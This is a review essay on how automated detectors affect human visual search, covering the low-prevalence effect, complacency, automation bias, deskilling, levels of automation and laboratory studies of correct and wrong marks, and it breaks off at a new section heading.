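# Keeping people active when AI helps them search: levels of help, sense of agency and passive reliance on automated detection

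## How people search, and what a detector changes

Visual search means looking for a particular thing, the target, among other things. People do it all day, and some do it for a living, such as radiologists looking for cancers and airport staff looking for weapons. Many of these professionals now work with a detector, an AI or other automatic system that points out possible targets.

### A knife in a tray

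An airport screener looking for a knife in a tray of belongings sees an X-ray image in artificial colours. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that metal appears blue, or black where no X-rays get through. Food, fabric and most explosives appear orange, and materials in between appear green. Objects are also partly transparent, and where two overlap the colour reflects their average, so a blade under something organic can lose its blue colour. Screeners often spend only about six seconds searching each image.

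A nearly empty tray can go straight through because nothing in it looks anything like a threat, but a fuller one needs searching. The screener sees the whole image at once but can recognise only a few objects at a time, so the order of looking matters. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) gives the standard account of how people set that order. In this model, the visual system builds a priority map, which ranks places in the image by how promising they are, and attention goes to the highest-ranked place. The ranking depends partly on the image (an odd-coloured item stands out) and partly on the goal (blue and black areas rank higher when the target is a knife). Recent history, reward and knowledge of where things usually are also affect it, though knowledge of location is little use with luggage, where anything can lie anywhere.

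This guidance is crude. People can detect a line that leans half a degree from vertical, but Wolfe reports that a line must differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees to draw attention. "Long and blue" is enough to bring the screener's eyes to a dark strip near the edge of the tray. The screener then identifies the strip by comparing it with a more exact memory of what knives look like, which Wolfe calls a target template. The strip is the rib of an umbrella, so attention moves to the next peak. Yu, Johal and Geng (2022) describe this as a continuous look-and-identify cycle in *Visual search guidance uses coarser template information than target-match decisions*. The eyes stop three or four times a second, or about twenty times in six seconds.

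A screener who finds no knife has to decide when to stop looking. In Wolfe's model, a quitting signal builds during the search, and the search ends when the signal reaches a threshold, which shifts with experience of earlier searches. The screener then clears the tray or rejects it so that it can be searched by hand. Screeners sometimes reject a tray without having found anything, because some trays are too cluttered to clear with confidence.

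The search can fail at more than one of these steps. The screener may never look at the knife, which Donnelly and colleagues class as a failure of guidance, or may look at it and take it for something harmless, which is a failure of decision. Researchers can distinguish the two by tracking eye movements. In one early study they describe, practice made people better at recognising targets and reduced the number of harmless objects they looked at, but it did not make them more likely to look at the target.

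### Misses, and why rare targets go missing

If a screener rejects a tray that contains a knife, that is a hit. Clearing that tray is a miss, and rejecting a harmless tray is a false alarm.

Even in a very easy search, for a plainly visible letter T among Ls, people routinely miss 5 to 10% of the Ts, according to Li, Hulleman and Wolfe in *Errors in visual search*. They showed each display twice to see whether people missed the same targets both times. With clear white letters, the misses were almost entirely random, and missing a T once did not predict missing it again. With faint letters on a noisy background, some of the misses repeated. If people miss a random 10% of targets, a second look at every display leaves about 1% unfound (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss the same targets every time, a second look by the same person adds nothing, so the help has to make the target easier to see or point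 to it.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of searched scenes or cases that contain a target. Laboratory experiments usually put a target in half of the displays, whereas Li and colleagues put the prevalence in breast cancer screening at three or four cancers per thousand cases. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that made the effect widely known. People missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of displays, 16% at 10% prevalence and 30% at 1%. The number of misses can still fall as targets become rarer. At these rates, people searching a thousand displays would miss 35 of 500 targets at 50% prevalence and three of ten at 1%.

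Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists, US airport screeners and drivers among the people affected, and describes the effect as stubborn. Airports reduce it somewhat by adding fictitious guns, knives and bombs to images of real bags. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study of working screeners in which these fictitious weapons appeared in 4% of images, which is rare but still more common than real weapons.

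There are two main explanations, and they are compatible. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. They also demand more evidence before they answer "present". Signal detection theory, the usual mathematics for yes-or-no judgements, separates this second change from a loss of ability. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and z for the conversion of a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve:

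- sensitivity, how well a person tells targets from other things: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion, how much evidence the person demands: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A hypothetical screener who misses 10% of knives and rejects 10% of harmless trays has a d′ of about 2.56 and a c of zero. If the screener becomes less willing to say "knife" but can still tell knives from harmless items equally well, d′ stays the same, while misses could rise to 30% and false alarms fall to about 2%.

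*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were more inclined to answer "absent". Their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. That average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right. Screeners and radiologists rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect in their work.

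A newer explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls at either 10% or 50% prevalence, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons prevalence explained little more once mind wandering was in the model. Despite the title, Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well. Their data support this, because mind wandering slowed people down on displays without a target and raised false alarms, whereas low prevalence speeds people up on those displays and usually lowers false alarms. Mind wandering probably accounts for some of the misses, but it is hard to see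 how it could produce the whole pattern.

### Adding a detector

A detector points to a place with a mark, which may be a box, an arrow, a sound or a vibration. Four settings matter most here:

- In medicine, computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks possible abnormalities in X-ray images, or in the live video of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.
- At airports, similar software outlines possible weapons and explosives in images of baggage.
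- Augmented-reality glasses and headsets lay arrows or outlines over the wearer's view of the real world.
- Object finders for people who are blind or have low vision (impaired sight that glasses cannot fully correct) use a camera to locate things like keys or a door, and guide the person by speech, tone or vibration.

Systems also differ in their level of help, which runs from improving the view to deciding and acting for the person.

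A bright box changes where a sighted searcher directs attention. Kunar suggests that people may be unable to avoid attending to a box that appears with the image. A correctly placed box therefore addresses failures of guidance by drawing the searcher's eyes to a target they might never have looked at. The searcher still has to judge what is inside the box and decide how long to search the rest of the image.

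There are four possible cases. A correct mark falls on a target, and a wrong mark falls on something else. A missing mark is a target that the detector leaves unmarked. In the remaining case, correct silence, there is no target and no mark. One image can contain more than one of these, as the design of Kunar's experiments shows. Volunteers with no medical training looked for cancers in 1,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) in each condition, and Kunar fixed in advance what the red boxes would do:

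| In the image | What the detector did | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| A cancer | Boxed the cancer (correct mark) | 60 |
| A cancer | Boxed another spot (wrong mark and missing mark together) | 20 |
| A cancer | Drew no box (missing mark) | 20 |
| No cancer | Boxed a harmless spot (wrong mark) | 225 |
| No cancer | Drew no box (correct silence) | 675 |

In these figures, boxes appeared on 305 images and sat on a cancer in 60 of them, about one in five. The other 695 images had no box, and 20 of those contained a cancer. Cancers were therefore present in 10% of all the images but only 2.9% of the unmarked ones. Any detector that is right more often than chance makes targets rarer in the images it leaves unmarked, and people are worst at finding rare targets. A person who looked only inside the boxes could find at most 60 of the 100 cancers. Real detectors have different error rates, and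 these figures don't show how people respond to them.

### Complacency, bias, deskilling and the sense of agency

Automation complacency means checking less than the task calls for because an automatic system seems reliable. Suppose baggage-screening software has outlined every knife for months, and the screener starts looking at unmarked trays for two seconds instead of six. The screener is complacent even if no tray that week holds a knife, because the term describes how carefully someone checks, whatever the result. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

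Automation bias means following an automatic system's output, or lack of output, despite other available evidence. For example, a doctor performing a colonoscopy thinks a fold in the bowel wall is normal, but the software draws a box around it, so the doctor records a polyp (a growth on the lining of the bowel). Or the doctor notices a suspicious patch, sees no box and moves on. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) calls the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error.

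Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. This distinction is useful for sorting experiments, but when a detector fails to mark a patch, either one can lead a doctor to miss it. The doctor may never have looked at the patch, or may have looked, had doubts and deferred to the detector because it had marked nothing there. Counting misses can't distinguish these cases, but eye tracking can help because it at least shows whether the doctor's eyes reached the patch.

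El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, define deskilling first as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and then, for medicine, as the gradual erosion of a clinician's own abilities. This section concerns the second meaning, a lasting loss of the ability to do a task unaided, caused by using automation. For example, after a year with polyp software, a doctor might find fewer polyps with the software off than before it was introduced. The usual explanation, set out in *Ontological deskilling* (2026), is that people who delegate a task lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. A trainee who has always searched with a detector's marks has no earlier skill to lose. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls this never-skilling, and uses mis-skilling for learning the detector's errors as if they were correct. It credits all three terms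 to Berzin and Topol.

The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and their results. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) gives the example of flipping a light switch and feeling that one has lit the room. In search, a woman with low vision might sweep her phone over a kitchen counter while a tone quickens near her keys. When her hand closes on them, she may feel that she found them or that the phone did. Researchers measure this experience with ratings and with indirect tests of timing. It differs from confidence in one's ability. Cornelio and colleagues (2022), in *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, contrast the belief "I could lift that weight" with the experience of lifting it. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* also argues for treating agency over decisions as separate from agency over movements.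 A screener who presses "reject" because a box appeared has controlled the finger movement, but may feel less that the judgement was their own.

Any of these can occur without the others. An experienced screener may become complacent and skip checks while the software is running, yet search as well as ever when it fails. A radiologist may examine every part of an image and still be biased into accepting an incorrect mark from the software. People's attitudes are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. In slides for the National Academies in 2021, Christopher Wickens noted that trust in automation often correlates only weakly with actual dependence on it.

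A loss of skill is hardest to notice in someone who still feels in control. During a colonoscopy, detection software may draw boxes around suspected polyps, but the doctor still steers the camera, chooses where to look and removes each polyp by hand, so every result follows from the doctor's own movements. After a year, the doctor may have become worse at spotting flat, pale polyps without the boxes. Nothing in the daily work would reveal this, because the software is on when the polyps are counted. Asking how in control the doctor feels would not reveal it either. To detect the loss, someone would have to test the doctor without the software and compare the results with the same doctor's performance before it was introduced.

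## Theory: levels of help and the incentive to check

### Ten levels and four stages

The theory of automation levels covered searching from the start. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance for tasks that included searching and recovering objects. The operator supervises a machine that does part of the work by itself, and Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale to describe how large that part is. The scale is best known from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), whose wording is paraphrased here and applied to a search for keys in a living room.

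| Level | What the computer does | Looking for keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person searches the room alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all the places where keys could be |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Marks three likely objects |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Names one place, the shelf beside the lamp |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | Fetches the object after a yes |
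| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | Fetches the object after a five-second wait |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | Fetches the object and announces it |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Fetches the object and answers questions about it |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | Fetches the object, perhaps silently |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Tidies the keys away as it sees fit |

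From level 5 upwards, the example needs a household robot. Most detectors in airports, hospitals and phones belong at levels 3 and 4, so the scale has six levels for machines that act and very few for machines that help someone see. It has no level for raising the contrast of the view, which may be all a person with low vision wants.

Parasuraman and colleagues divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Automation can help at any stage, and the help at each stage can range from slight to complete.

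Suppose a man with low vision is looking for his keys in the living room, wearing glasses with a camera and a display. Help with acquiring information changes what reaches his eyes. The glasses could raise the contrast of the whole room, and he would still do all the searching. A higher level of help at the same stage would dim everything that isn't metallic, which would speed up the search but hide keys inside a leather case.

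To help with analysing information, software compares the objects in view with what it has learned about keys and marks three candidates, on the shelf, the sofa and the floor. He looks at each and decides which, if any, are his. If the glasses name one place and he simply goes there, they have helped with choosing too. Finally, a vibrating wristband could guide his hand left and then forward until his fingers touch the keys. This is only partial help with acting, because his own arm makes the movement. Experiments on the sense of agency, covered later, test whether people feel less in control as the help increases.

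In many jobs, analysing and choosing are clearly separate, as when a doctor diagnoses an illness and then picks a treatment. In a search they are harder to separate, because recognising the target usually settles what to do next. The way people use a detector matters as much as its design. Baggage software may draw boxes only to show a screener where to look, but it is in effect choosing if the screener rejects every tray with a box and clears every tray without one.

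The four stages also make it harder to rank systems. Dimming most of the room is a lot of help at an early stage, and suggesting one place to look is a little help at a late stage. There is no agreed way to decide which of these is more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on a similar difficulty in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. According to the report, several airlines wrote strict levels of automation into their policies but later gave them up, because pilots could combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that fitted no single ranking. Similarly, the wearer of the key-finding glasses could turn off the contrast and the marks and keep the wristband, so a list of the functions in use describes his situation better than a number from one to ten.

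### Timing, grading and who names the target

Two systems at the same level can still work very differently, for example in their timing. A detector can show its marks before the person starts looking, during the search, after the person has answered, or only on request.

Marks that appear at the start save the most time, but they draw the person's eyes before the person has formed any view of the image. Showing the marks afterwards keeps the two searches separate and makes any disagreement between person and detector easy to see. However, it requires a complete unaided search every time, and a person who knows that marks are coming may not search carefully. Help on request leaves the person in charge, but people ask for help when they have doubts, and a screener who has overlooked a knife may have no doubts. Some tasks also limit the options. Polyp software marks the live video because the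 doctor would have to reinsert the camera to check a mark that appeared after it was withdrawn.

Another choice is whether marks are yes-or-no or graded. A detector typically scores each suspicious place and marks those that score above a threshold. Say two dark strips in a bag score 0.95 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 gives both the same red box, while a threshold of 0.6 leaves the second unmarked. A graded display might put a thick outline around the first and a thin one around the second, which shows the screener that the second result is less certain. Graded marks take longer to interpret, though, and they help only if the scores match the real chance that a target is present. If developers tuned the detector on images half of which held a target, its scores will probably be too high in a place where only one image in a hundred does.

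Either the user or the software also has to set the target of the search. The man looking for his keys can say "keys" to the glasses, or the glasses can announce whatever they recognise as he turns his head. If he has named the target, silence means that the software looked for keys and found none in view. If he hasn't, silence could mean that there are no keys, or that keys aren't on the list of things the glasses announce. Detectors for professionals usually have a fixed list. Software built to mark polyps may leave another kind of abnormality unmarked however well it works, so a doctor who takes a clear screen to mean a bowel free of abnormalities is relying on the software to find things it wasn't trained to detect.

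### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in their review that complacency arises when several tasks compete, and they attribute it to how people divide their attention. A person with more to do than they can attend to has to neglect something, and the obvious candidate is a task that a reliable machine is already doing. On this account, people can become complacent without being lazy, and telling them to be careful should do little to prevent it.

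The classic evidence is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a simplified flight simulation steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they noticed nearly all of its failures.

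A person may fail to look at the gauge, or may look at it while thinking about something else and take in nothing. Skipping a check usually has no bad result, so the person learns that it is safe. Each uneventful skip reinforces the habit until someone notices the machine making a mistake. Trust then drops, usually temporarily. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it.

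The theory fits visual search well, but not completely. A doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera, clean the lens and monitor the patient while searching for polyps, whereas a radiologist may have only the image to deal with. The theory could still apply within the image, because the radiologist has to divide the same few seconds of looking between marked and unmarked places. But this extends the original account, and evidence from cockpit-style tasks can't establish it.

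### Does more automation make failures worse?

If a machine does more of a job, the person has more to take over when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) examined this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a later stage, or a higher level within a stage, as more automation. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no trend.

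| What was measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlation between automation and workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

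The effect looked much stronger in six experiments that compared help with information to help with choosing an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing and acting wherever they might have to take over. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it seems, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The correlations in those two were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from research teams that included Onnasch and Manzey.

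The result is also hard to apply to search because the breakdown measure covered cases where the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand, as if a screener's detector shut down in the middle of a shift. When a detector fails to mark a target, it keeps working and nothing alerts the screener. Onnasch and colleagues grouped errors of that kind, such as overlooking a problem because the automation had raised no alarm, with awareness of the situation. The evidence there was more mixed, with awareness falling as automation increased in five experiments, showing no trend in four and rising in two.

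Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about skilled workers. Fourteen used students. Of the other four, one found worse routine performance with more automation, two found no difference, and one, with airline pilots in a full simulator, found an improvement. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well people took over by hand, and it found no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such conclusions can be soundly based on ranking conditions by statistical significance.

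They also reported their own data from licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Routine performance and workload did not differ across four levels of automated procedures, and awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) argued the point at length in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, which also used a full-scope simulator study with expert operators. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that features of the simulation and its measures limited what anyone could conclude from it.

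The critics have shown that the effect isn't a general law of skilled work, but so few studies of experts measured how they take over when automation fails that we can't conclude they do it well. People who search baggage or mammograms are experts, but they make a short, repeated judgement on each image, which is closer to a student experiment than to running a power station. It seems reasonable to expect some version of the trade-off in search, though we can't assume how large it is.

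### What a check is worth

Calling someone complacent assumes that they should have checked more. The right amount of checking depends on the detector, the person and the target.

Among 1,000 images, 10 contain a target. The detector marks 9 of these (90%) and wrongly marks about 50 of the other 990 (5%). The person has about 59 marked images, of which 9 contain a target, and about 941 unmarked images, of which one does.

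Checking the marks is worthwhile because roughly one in six or seven is correct, and looking inside the box usually shows which. Searching the unmarked images has almost no benefit, since someone who searches all of them will look at about 940 images for a single target and may still miss it.

Suppose the person misses 30% of targets when searching alone, close to what Wolfe and colleagues found at this prevalence, and always recognises a target inside a mark. With D for the share of targets that the detector marks, m for the share that the person misses in images they check, and k for the share of unmarked images they check:

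share of targets missed = (1 − D) × [1 − k(1 − m)]

Here are the results for this detector and for a worse one that marks only 60% of targets.

| What the person does | Missed with the 90% detector | Missed with the 60% detector |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every unmarked image | 3% | 12% |
| Checks half of them | 6.5% | 26% |
| Checks none of them | 10% | 40% |
| Searches without a detector | 30% | 30% |

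With the better detector, even a person who never checks does far better than a person alone. At six seconds an image, looking at only the marked images takes about 6 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for all 1,000. Passive reliance still misses some targets, most of which full checking would find.

With the worse detector, a person who never checks the unmarked images misses 40% of targets and would do better with the detector switched off. To match their unaided search, they would have to check at least 36% of the unmarked images. Never checking is worse than unaided search whenever the detector misses a larger share of targets than the person does.

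However, the two detectors feel similar in daily use. With the worse one, about one unmarked image in 236 contains a target. A person who skips the checks sees no targets among the unmarked images with either detector, so they can't tell from their work which one they have.

A system at one of the upper levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which clears unmarked trays automatically, sets k to zero for everyone. Its results are those in the "checks none" row, however skilled or diligent the staff are.

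### If both miss the same targets

The table assumes that the person's errors and the detector's errors are independent, so the person is as likely to find a target the detector missed as any other target. This is often doubtful. For example, a flat, pale polyp may be hard for both a doctor and software to detect for the same reason.

In the worst case for the 90% detector, the one target it misses is among the three that the person would miss alone. Full checking then leaves 10% of targets unfound, the same as no checking, so about an hour and a half of extra searching finds no more targets. With the 60% detector, the three targets that the person misses could all be among the four that the detector misses. Full checking would then leave 30% unfound, the same as unaided search.

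The overlap may also be partial. If the person misses 30% of all targets but 60% of those that the detector leaves unmarked, full checking with the better detector leaves 6% unfound instead of 3%. The detector might also miss targets that any person would recognise, such as an object at an odd angle, and in the best case full checking would find everything.

The calculation should therefore use the person's miss rate on targets that the detector left unmarked, rather than their overall miss rate. A hospital could estimate this only by collecting such cases and testing its doctors on them. The low-prevalence effect adds to the problem, because only about 0.1% of the unmarked images hold a target. If that pushed the person's miss rate from 30% to 50%, full checking would leave 5% of targets unfound, even if the targets the detector missed were no harder than usual for the person to see.

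### When to check

Checking an unmarked image is worth its cost when

p × d × V > C

where p is the chance that the image contains a target, d is the chance that the person would find it by checking, V is the value of finding it, and C is the cost of the check. If the errors are independent, d is 0.7 in the example. With the 90% detector, p is about 1 in 940, so a person makes about 1,350 checks for every extra target found. With the 60% detector the figure is about 340, and for someone searching without a detector it is about 140.

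At six seconds a check, 1,350 checks take two and a quarter hours. Finding a cancer that would otherwise be missed would justify that time, but finding a pair of nail scissors might not. The checks also produce false alarms, about 27 for every extra target found if the person wrongly flags 2% of the harmless images they check. In an airport that means opening 27 bags, and in a clinic it could mean calling back 27 patients for tests.

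Under this rule, checking can be worthwhile for one person but not for another. Each check takes the screener effort and may bring complaints about the queue, while most of the benefit of finding a knife goes to the passengers. The screener may therefore be better off skipping checks even when checking is well worth it for everyone else. An employer can change this by giving screeners more targets to find. If an airport added 20 fictitious weapons to the unmarked images, and made sure that the detector left them unmarked, about one unmarked image in 46 would contain a target, instead of one in 940.

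People also act on their beliefs about these quantities, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which reviews reliance on language models, describes earlier work that explains reliance by how often people think the system is right, how often they think they would be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. These correspond closely to the terms of the rule. A screener who thinks the detector is better than it is will underestimate p. One who has lost confidence in their own ability to spot things will underestimate d, and will skip checks even if they judge the detector accurately.

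### What counts as over-reliance

Under this rule, a person over-relies on a detector when they skip a check that would have been worth making, and under-relies when they make one that wasn't. Whether a check is worth making should depend on its effects on everyone, or a screener who skips checks to avoid complaints would count as relying correctly. By the same test, accepting marks without looking inside them would be over-reliance in almost any setting when there are five or six wrong marks for every correct one.

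Under this definition, whether someone over-relied depends on what they could have known beforehand, so a missed target doesn't prove over-reliance. Someone may skip a check for good reason and be unlucky. Ibrahim and colleagues give the usual definition, which depends more on the outcome. Under it, people over-rely when they accept a wrong output or delegate a task when that is undesirable. They also stress that over-reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind.

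Experimenters need something they can count. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that there is no agreed rate at which people ought to accept a system's suggestions, and list three tests from earlier research. Reliance may count as excessive if people accept suggestions:

- more often than the system is right
- more often when the suggestion is wrong than when it is right
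- more often when it is wrong and they would have been right alone than when it is right and they would have been wrong alone.

These tests are poor at detecting passive reliance on a detector's silence when targets are rare. In the example, an unmarked image is free of targets 99.9% of the time with the better detector and 99.6% of the time with the worse one. A person who never checks accepts silence 100% of the time, which exceeds the detector's accuracy on unmarked images by less than half a percentage point in both cases, even though the better detector misses 10% of targets and the worse one misses 40%. The other two tests don't identify this person at all, because someone who accepts every silence accepts right and wrong ones equally often. Researchers studying search need to count the unmarked targets that people miss and compare that number with what the same people find unaided.

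The checking rule values each image separately. If regular searching keeps a person good at it, each check has some value even when the image is empty, and the rule leaves that value out. A person who looks only at marked images searches about 59 in every 1,000, or one-seventeenth of what they would search alone. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular case, from over-dependence, a lasting habit of using the system in place of one's own judgement. A person could follow the rule correctly on every image and still become over-dependent, because no single skipped check measurably harms their skill.

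## Laboratory experiments: what correct, wrong and missing marks do to a search

The calculations so far have assumed how people respond to marks. Experiments can measure their responses, because the researcher decides in advance which displays contain a target and where the marks go. The researcher can also fit fifty mistakes into an hour, while a good detector might take weeks to make that many.

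### A red circle that is usually right

One of the simplest of these experiments comes from Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*. People looked for a rotated letter T among rotated Ls, on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue in a mammogram. Each display had twelve letters, and a third of the displays contained a T. The analysis covered 163 people, most of whom took part online, in three groups:

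- One group searched unaided.
- One group saw a red circle that was usually right. It surrounded the T in 75% of the displays that had one, and an L in the other 25%.
- One group saw a circle that was usually wrong, with those shares reversed.

For both groups with circles, half of the displays without a T also had a circle around an L.

| | Unaided | Circle usually wrong | Circle usually right |
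|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on an L | 4.4 s (same displays, no circle) | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

The circle that was usually right helped overall, with no reliable change in false alarms. But when it surrounded an L, people found only 42% of the Ts elsewhere in the display, far fewer than people who had no circle. In those displays the L was wrongly marked and the T was missing a mark, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two errors lowered detection.

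If people always behaved like the group whose circle was usually right, the circle would have to be on the T in about 45% of the displays with a circle to match unaided search (0.45 × 89% + 0.55 × 42% ≈ 63%). But people adapt. The group whose circle was usually wrong lost almost nothing when it was wrong and still gained when it was right.

Participants also adapted quickly. The difference appeared in the first 30 displays of the experiment, after 50 practice displays with feedback. When the circle was in the wrong place, the group with the better circle found 48% of the Ts, compared with 65% for people searching unaided.

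### Arrows and outlines in a headset

Marks could save more time in a room than on a small display, because a room takes longer to search. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, built 48 objects out of toy blocks and spread them around a room on the floor, tables and a shelf. The 56 students in the analysis wore Microsoft's see-through HoloLens 2 headset. They studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. They searched either without help or with the headset displaying a green arrow that pointed to the object, a small map with the object boxed, or the picture, which stayed in view.

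If someone checks objects one at a time, the average search takes about

a + nT/2

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect one and reject it, and a is the time needed to confirm the find and respond. A correct arrow leaves only one object to inspect, so the time falls to a + T. The arrow saved about 10 seconds, which with 48 objects works out at roughly 0.4 seconds for each object the students no longer had to check.

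For half of the students, two of the twelve arrows were wrong. In those searches the arrow pointed to a lookalike, and the right answer was "not present". The students gave the right answer 89% of the time when the arrow was correct and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective help also produced the strongest automation bias.

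That is probably true, but the fall from 89% to 13% overstates it. The picture always showed the true target, even when the room contained only a lookalike. Students with the picture still gave a wrong answer in 57% of these searches, although nothing was pointing at the lookalike. The arrow raised this to 87%. This 30-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the arrow's harm, although the picture also let students compare each object directly with the target instead of relying on memory.

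Overruling the arrow also took a long time. Students who did so correctly took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who got it wrong. A person can only be sure that an object is missing after looking at everything else in the room, so a student who doubted the arrow had to either accept the lookalike or do most of the search that the arrow was supposed to save.

*Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three later experiments in which the true target stayed in the scene when a mark was wrong, so that anyone who doubted the mark could still find it. Students looked for rocks, logs and pieces of metal or plastic in outdoor scenes. One group used a very wide desktop screen, another wore the HoloLens, and a third moved along a path in virtual reality. Every student completed one block with marks that were always right and another with marks that were wrong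 about one time in six. The error rates below come from the block with some wrong marks, and the times come from both blocks.

| Setting | Students | Errors unaided | Errors, correct mark | Errors, wrong mark | Time unaided | Time with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 47 | 13% | 3% | 25% | 5.0 s | 3.2 s |
| Headset | 33 | 25% | 3% | 51% | 8.6 s | 4.5 s |
| Virtual reality | 40 | 48% | 13% | 58% | 13.2 s | 9.0 s |

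Imperfect marks still helped on balance. In the headset, students made errors in 11% of searches with marks and 25% without. But when a mark was wrong, errors roughly doubled on the desktop and in the headset. Warden describes the automation bias as strongest in virtual reality, where the standardised gap between correct and wrong marks was largest. Compared with unaided search, however, wrong marks did the most harm in the headset. Students in virtual reality made so many errors without marks that a wrong one could add only about ten percentage points.

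At these rates, headset marks would do more harm than good if fewer than about 55% of them were right. Warden cites Wickens and Dixon's earlier estimate of 70% for automation in general. Both figures depend on how well people do alone, so no single threshold will suit every task.

The students didn't always go straight to the mark. On the desktop, each extra object in the scene added about a tenth of a second to an unaided search and about three hundredths of a second to a search with marks. If they had gone straight to the mark every time, extra objects should have added no time to a search with marks. Some of this looking around may have been for a second kind of target, described below, rather than to check the mark.

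Warden also tested pairs of marks, in which one mark gave the general direction, such as an arrow in the middle of the view, and the other gave the exact place, such as an outline around the object. Searches with pairs were faster on average than searches with single marks, but on the desktop and in virtual reality an exact mark alone was just as fast. Adding a direction mark saved time only in the headset, where searches took 4.0 seconds with a pair and 4.8 with an exact mark alone. The headset's display covered 43 degrees of a 157-degree-wide scene, so an outline could easily be out of view until the student followed the arrow and turned.

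When a pair of marks was wrong, both marks indicated the same wrong object. Combining the three experiments, Warden found slightly more errors with a wrong pair than with a single wrong mark. Both marks came from the same system, so their agreement was not extra evidence, but some students may have treated it that way.

The researchers in these studies scripted the errors. In *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024) used YOLOv5, a machine-learning model that recognises objects, to study imperfect marks in a headset. They gave 53 people marks that were either 100% or 88.9% accurate, and compared both groups with search without marks. Marks improved performance and shortened searches, but the group with imperfect marks did much worse than the group with perfect ones and often followed the wrong marks. At 88.9% accuracy, someone who followed every mark would be right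 in eight searches out of nine, so following is a reasonable habit for anyone who can't tell which mark is wrong.

### Objects that never get a mark

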